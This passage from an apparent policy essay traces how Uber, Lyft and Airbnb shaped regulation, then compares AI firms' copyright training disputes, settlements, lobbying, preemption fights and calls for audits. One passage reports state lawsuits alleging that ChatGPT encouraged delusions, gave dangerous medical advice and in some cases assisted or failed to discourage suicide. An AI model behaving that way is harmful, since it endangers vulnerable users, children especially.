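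The pay guarantee was also less generous than it sounded, because it excluded time spent waiting for a request. A driver busy for 40 minutes of each hour would be guaranteed only 80 per cent of the hourly minimum wage, plus the mileage payment, which also had to cover fuel and wear on the car.

The companies spent over $200 million (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). Opponents, mostly unions, spent about a tenth of that. The measure passed with roughly 59 per cent of the vote.

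The measure's drafters had also made it very hard to change. Legislators could amend it only in ways that furthered its purpose, and only with a seven-eighths majority in each chamber, so 11 of the Assembly's 80 members could block an amendment. Legislators could still ask voters to repeal it, but that would mean another expensive campaign.

Drivers and a union challenged the measure in court. They argued that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, so voters could not remove drivers from it. In July 2024 the state supreme court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that voters share the power to make such laws.

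### A union for contractors

The companies did lose one part of the measure. Proposition 22 had also required a seven-eighths majority for any law that let an organisation bargain on drivers' behalf, but an appeals court struck out that clause in 2023. In 2025 legislators passed AB 1340, which gives drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors. LegiScan's *CA AB1340* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 60 to 15, short of the 70 votes in favour that the clause would have required.

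AB 1340 was partly the result of a bargain. Uber, Lyft and the Service Employees International Union announced their joint support for it in August 2025, and the state also reduced the insurance that the companies had to carry against accidents caused by underinsured drivers. As described in the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *AB 1340* (2025), the bill would allow a union with the support of 10 per cent of active drivers to obtain their contact details, and one with 30 per cent could qualify to represent them all. The state's labour board certified a union on 9 September 2026, but the union has yet to negotiate a first contract.

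Drivers' advocates disagree about how much drivers have won. Rideshare Drivers United, a separate drivers' group, welcomed the organising effort but said real change would take much more than bargaining. Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, asks whether agreements like this one legitimise Uber's business model, since drivers still lack employees' protections. He contrasts them with the approach in British Columbia, which reclassified platform workers as employees. Uber drivers in the city of Victoria then unionised and won a contract in April 2026. California's law could still raise drivers' pay, but it leaves Uber's central gain from Proposition 22 intact.

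### New York caps Uber after all

In August 2018, three years after Uber defeated Mayor Bill de Blasio's proposed limit, New York's city council voted 39 to 6 for a one-year freeze on most new licences for ride-hailing vehicles, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars. It also told the city's taxi regulator to set minimum pay for drivers. The regulator extended the freeze in 2019.

Uber repeated many of its earlier arguments, including that a cap would hurt people in areas that taxis avoided. But the politics had changed. Traffic was worse, and several taxi and hire-car drivers, some heavily in debt, had killed themselves in the previous months. Drivers' groups had organised around those deaths and drivers' falling incomes.

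Even so, Uber's 2015 victory delayed limits on its growth, and the company kept nearly everything it gained during the delay. By the city's count, the number of for-hire vehicles of all kinds had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 by the time the council froze further growth. The freeze took none of those cars off the road, and it made it harder for a new competitor to assemble a fleet.

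### Why some gains lasted

The best predictor of whether a gain lasted is who could undo it. Airbnb and Uber each won a California ballot vote after vastly outspending their opponents. Airbnb only defeated a proposal, and San Francisco's supervisors voted to tighten the rules seven months later. Uber's win created a law that legislators had little power to change. State preemption gave Uber similar protection from city councils in Texas, but New York State's 2017 law on ride-hailing let New York City keep control of its own rules, so the city council could impose the cap.

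The power to regulate short lets was of little use to a city that could not enforce its rules. New York had been able to ban them for decades, but Airbnb grew there anyway. The city succeeded in restricting them once it made platforms check registrations before taking bookings. Airbnb was vulnerable to this because it handles the payments, which is partly why strangers could rent from each other so easily. If guests had paid hosts in cash, the business would have been much harder to control. Enforcement was less of an obstacle in the dispute over Uber's drivers because a court could order the company to change their status, so it was more important for Uber to change the law itself.

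Organised opponents helped to turn complaints into legislation. Renters are numerous but scattered, while hotels have money and an obvious interest in limiting short lets. Charles River Associates, a consultancy critical of the restrictions, points to hotel associations' large contributions to local campaigns, and Airbnb emphasises that the hotel industry lobbied for Local Law 18. Pollman and Barry describe this kind of "bootleggers and Baptists" alliance, but here it worked against the regulatory entrepreneur, with tenants providing the moral case and hotels much of the money. The hotels' self-interest does not show that the tenants were wrong, though it may help explain why New York kept a law that did so little for rents.

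Organisation alone was not enough. California's unions were well organised in 2020 and still lost badly. They made progress five years later, when a court had lowered the number of votes they needed and the companies wanted something in return.

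## Are AI firms following the same course?

Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite lessons from earlier technology companies. Thierer concludes that permissionless innovation worked and should continue with AI. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office in 2022, treats ride-hailing as a warning that companies can set their own rules while everyone else is still debating them.

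### Thierer's case for a pause

Thierer's recent work on AI uses the internet of the 1990s as a precedent more than it uses Uber. He credits Congress with letting digital technology be "born free", and he wants the same for AI. Chatbot makers needed no licence to launch, so they had less to evade than Uber did. Thierer wants to stop legislators from adding rules too early.

In April 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* asked Congress for a temporary ban on new AI-specific rules. The pause would give small firms room to grow and officials time to find out which problems needed a law. Existing consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

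His two precedents suggest such a pause could last a long time. Congress limited taxes on internet access in 1998 and made the limit permanent in 2016. In 2004 it restricted regulation of commercial human spaceflight, and that restriction now runs until 2028.

That summer Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, objected that AI would change too quickly for a freeze that long, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

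Thierer returned to Congress in September with a more detailed plan, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. He wanted Congress to preempt state rules on the most advanced ("frontier") models and state requirements that companies audit their systems for bias. Under his plan, federal standards bodies would oversee the safety of frontier models. States could still enforce their general laws against harmful uses of AI and decide how their own police and schools used it. The Cato Institute (2025) made a related case, noting that states had been less active in the internet's early years.

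Thierer has a good reply to the case for state experiments. A developer cannot easily build a different frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rule for all of them. But this is an argument for one national rule, and a moratorium would not create one. When Texas preempted Austin's ride-hailing law, it at least replaced it with a statewide permit. Thierer says Congress "can" consider light federal rules on transparency or liability, but his plan does not depend on Congress doing so.

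### The comparison with Uber

Nelson (2025), in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, argues that AI firms describe their technology as too new and too fast for existing law, much as Uber and Lyft claimed to fall outside taxi rules. Citing Pollman and Barry, she contends that companies often engineer the gap between innovation and regulation, and that it is not an inevitable result of the speed of technology. Her argument directly challenges Thierer's "pacing problem".

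Her essay is stronger on ride-hailing than on AI. It mentions lawsuits over training data and competition but does not show that any AI firm planned to change the law. It also describes Uber's strategy as regulatory arbitrage, which Pollman and Barry carefully distinguished from regulatory entrepreneurship. The dispute over training data is much better evidence of what AI firms intended.

### Copying before the courts had ruled

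Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, including books and news articles under copyright. They mostly copied these works without permission, before any court had decided whether fair use covered the copying. In March 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, urged the White House to protect training as fair use, arguing that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. By mid-September copyright owners had filed about fifty lawsuits.

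In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with the developers on training, for very different reasons. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, William Alsup considered training highly "transformative", meaning that it used the books for a new purpose instead of replacing them. He also allowed Anthropic to buy and scan printed books. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and he held that fair use did not cover keeping them in a permanent library. He quoted Amodei as wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

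Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He thought a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for human-written ones, even if none of them copied a sentence, and that training without permission would often be illegal. Mass Law Blog warned that this theory could seriously damage generative AI if other courts adopted it. The law professor Edward Lee (2025) discussed both rulings at a July Senate hearing titled "Too Big to Prosecute?"

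### What $1.5 billion bought

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company deliberately infringes, and the case covered about 482,000 books, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) notes that this was set to be the largest payout ever in a US copyright case. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

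The settlement comes to about $3,100 a book before legal fees, roughly four times the usual legal minimum of $750 and 2 per cent of the maximum. It equals about 30 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2025, which was just over $5 billion, and about 11 per cent in February 2026, when annualised revenue was $14 billion. Even the lower figure is a far larger share of revenue than Uber gave up in its Australian settlement.

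The settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them, but no reason to ask authors for permission. A developer can buy a book for perhaps $20 and scan it, which Alsup considered legal. Piracy cost Anthropic over a hundred times as much as buying the same books would have, and no sensible company would choose it again at that price. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. It also raised $13 billion from investors in the same month that it settled.

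Insurers took the risk more seriously than that comparison suggests. Solow-Niederman cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that insurers were reluctant to cover AI firms fully, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. The sums at stake in other cases are much larger. By one estimate, The New York Times could claim $7.5 billion to $300 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and more if it proved deliberate infringement.

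### ROSS loses, and OpenAI waits

ROSS Intelligence, a smaller company, lost in court after training a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. *Borrow First, Justify Later*, by VLAA, a group that gives legal help to artists, points out that ROSS had asked for permission to use the material. ROSS went ahead without permission. A trial court found that it had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 summaries, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, agreed that this was not fair use.

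The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle the law for generative AI. ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel is not usually a substitute for that novel. Like Napster, ROSS faced a private opponent, and it had shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The New York Times has asked the court for the strongest remedy, the destruction of models trained on its articles. ChatGPT was about a year old when the Times sued in December 2023, and hundreds of millions of people now use it every week. Federal judges weigh the public interest before ordering a company to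 withdraw a product, so the delay has made that remedy much harder to grant, even if the Times is right about the law.

### Was it a plan?

Defenders of the developers argue that mass copying began in universities. Researchers there spent decades trying to make AI work and found that larger and more varied datasets improved models. Companies adopted the method once it showed promise. The defenders conclude that if a university may copy works to study machine learning, a company that does so for the same purpose should not automatically lose its fair use defence.

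This history is good evidence against the charge that developers started copying in order to change the law. They adopted the method because it worked. The history is a weaker excuse for what came later. A company selling a chatbot stands to gain much more from the copying than a laboratory publishing a paper, and research practice did not require Anthropic to keep a library of pirated books. OpenAI's lobbying over fair use also came later, so the company is closer to the borderline case of Federal Express than to Uber.

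Solow-Niederman finds a different kind of opportunism. OpenAI has argued that its training data was public, and so free to use, but has refused to disclose the same data, calling it confidential. She thinks this is possible because copyright and privacy law both govern data but follow different logics, and companies can rely on whichever suits them. Two early privacy suits over scraping, against OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, failed. Developers also buy data from publishers or obtain users' consent through terms of service. Both methods favour companies that already have money or users.

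Powerful copyright owners can still force AI firms into a quick retreat. In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator that could use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. Film companies and trade groups protested, and OpenAI promised them more control. An ordinary person whose blog posts ended up in a training set has no comparable influence.

### A product before its rules

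Generative AI came into wide use faster than Uber, which took years to become comparably widespread in even one city. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to the R Street Institute's *Hollywood vs. Silicon Valley and the Future of America’s AI Leadership*. Hartley, in *AI regulation is coming to your state*, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the US labour force used generative AI at work in 2026.

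OpenAI did not have to defy a regulator to launch in the United States, because no agency licensed chatbots. It also responded differently from Uber when a regulator objected. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy, changed its privacy notices and returned about four weeks later.

General laws applied to chatbots from the beginning, and states have started to enforce them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at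 OpenAI* (2026).

Thierer could fairly say that these suits show his approach working, since he wants states to deal with real harms under existing law. They also show its drawback, because the states sued almost four years after ChatGPT's launch and the harms they allege include deaths.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the industry wants to escape even this kind of enforcement. Its requests for a special regulator, preemption of state law and immunity from antitrust rules would all, she says, detach AI from ordinary law. She prefers stronger liability, enforced by many states and private plaintiffs, because a company that captures one federal agency cannot capture all of these enforcers. Her argument applies more to a broad moratorium than to Thierer's version, which leaves general state law in force.

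### From Airbnb to OpenAI

The clearest personal link between the two industries is Chris Lehane. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House and joined Airbnb in 2015, the year it defeated Proposition F in San Francisco. *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* (Albergotti, 2024) describes him as Airbnb's former head of global policy and public affairs. Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 and was in charge of its global policy by August.

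In *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky reports that its subject also helped create Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political fund, which became the model for a similar AI fund called Leading the Future. The AI fund launched in August 2025 with backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It raised $125 million that year to oppose a patchwork of state AI laws and the politicians who promote them.

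Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Bores lost his primary in June 2026. By then the governor had rewritten the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI rules.

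Lehane now describes his approach as "reverse federalism". Bordelon (2026) reports in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI is asking large states to pass similar laws that it can accept, and counts California and New York as successes. Uber turned to state governments to override cities, while OpenAI is turning to them to create a national standard through state laws. OpenAI's approach relies on much the same power of large states that Thierer complains about.

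Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber in its fight with New York, told Semafor in *Silicon Valley’s go-to fixer on AI’s unfixable problem* (2026) that he advises none of the leading AI developers. He also doubts that Uber's methods would help them. His career alone is limited evidence about the whole industry.

### Users who will not fight

Tusk's main reason is that Uber's passengers loved the service and would write to politicians to keep it, while people use ChatGPT more like a phone company and don't want to "fight to the death" for it. He also expects that a frontier developer that broke the law would risk far harsher penalties than Uber, which could withstand having its drivers' cars impounded.

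Opinion polls support him. In October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* concludes that donations and attack ads will not be nearly enough to prevent regulation. Tusk thinks the attacks on Bores actually won him votes, though Tusk was supporting one of Bores's opponents and sells political advice to startups.

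People may dislike the industry and still want to keep its products. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular model, in August 2025, users complained so loudly that the company restored access for paying customers within days. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI would have stronger reasons to object to a ban. Even an unpopular developer might become hard to restrain. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because its collapse would have damaged the empire.

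### Asking for limits

Leading AI developers differ most from Uber in having asked for binding rules. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observes that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws.

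Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that startups cannot. Tusk, who is friendlier to the industry, says that a company with the best safeguards may want the highest possible standards as a "regulatory moat". In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) sees the warnings of catastrophe as a distraction from the more immediate danger of letting developers decide how to govern themselves.

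Anthropic had anticipated some of this. The framework it published in June would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, Quartz (2026) reported, so most startups would be exempt. Even for a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold, a $10 million compliance bill would be 2 per cent of its revenue, too little to be much of a barrier to entry. The proposed pause is harder to judge, because it would delay Anthropic's own work but would also keep the leading companies ahead if it delayed every rival.

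OpenAI's record gives more reason for doubt. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed licensing developers of large language models, but Lapowsky reports that he has since retreated from the idea. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. A company gives up very little by calling for regulation in general, so its position on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

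Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* raises almost the opposite concern to Sacks's, that the industry will accept weak federal rules to block stronger state ones. The FRONTIER bill in Congress shows how hard it can be to tell the two concerns apart. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require transparency reports, independent audits and incident reporting, and create an emergency authority. It would also preempt state law on three functions but let states regulate how companies deploy AI. Sacks's objection applies to any cost the audits impose on startups and the critics' to the preemption, so resolving one would leave the other.
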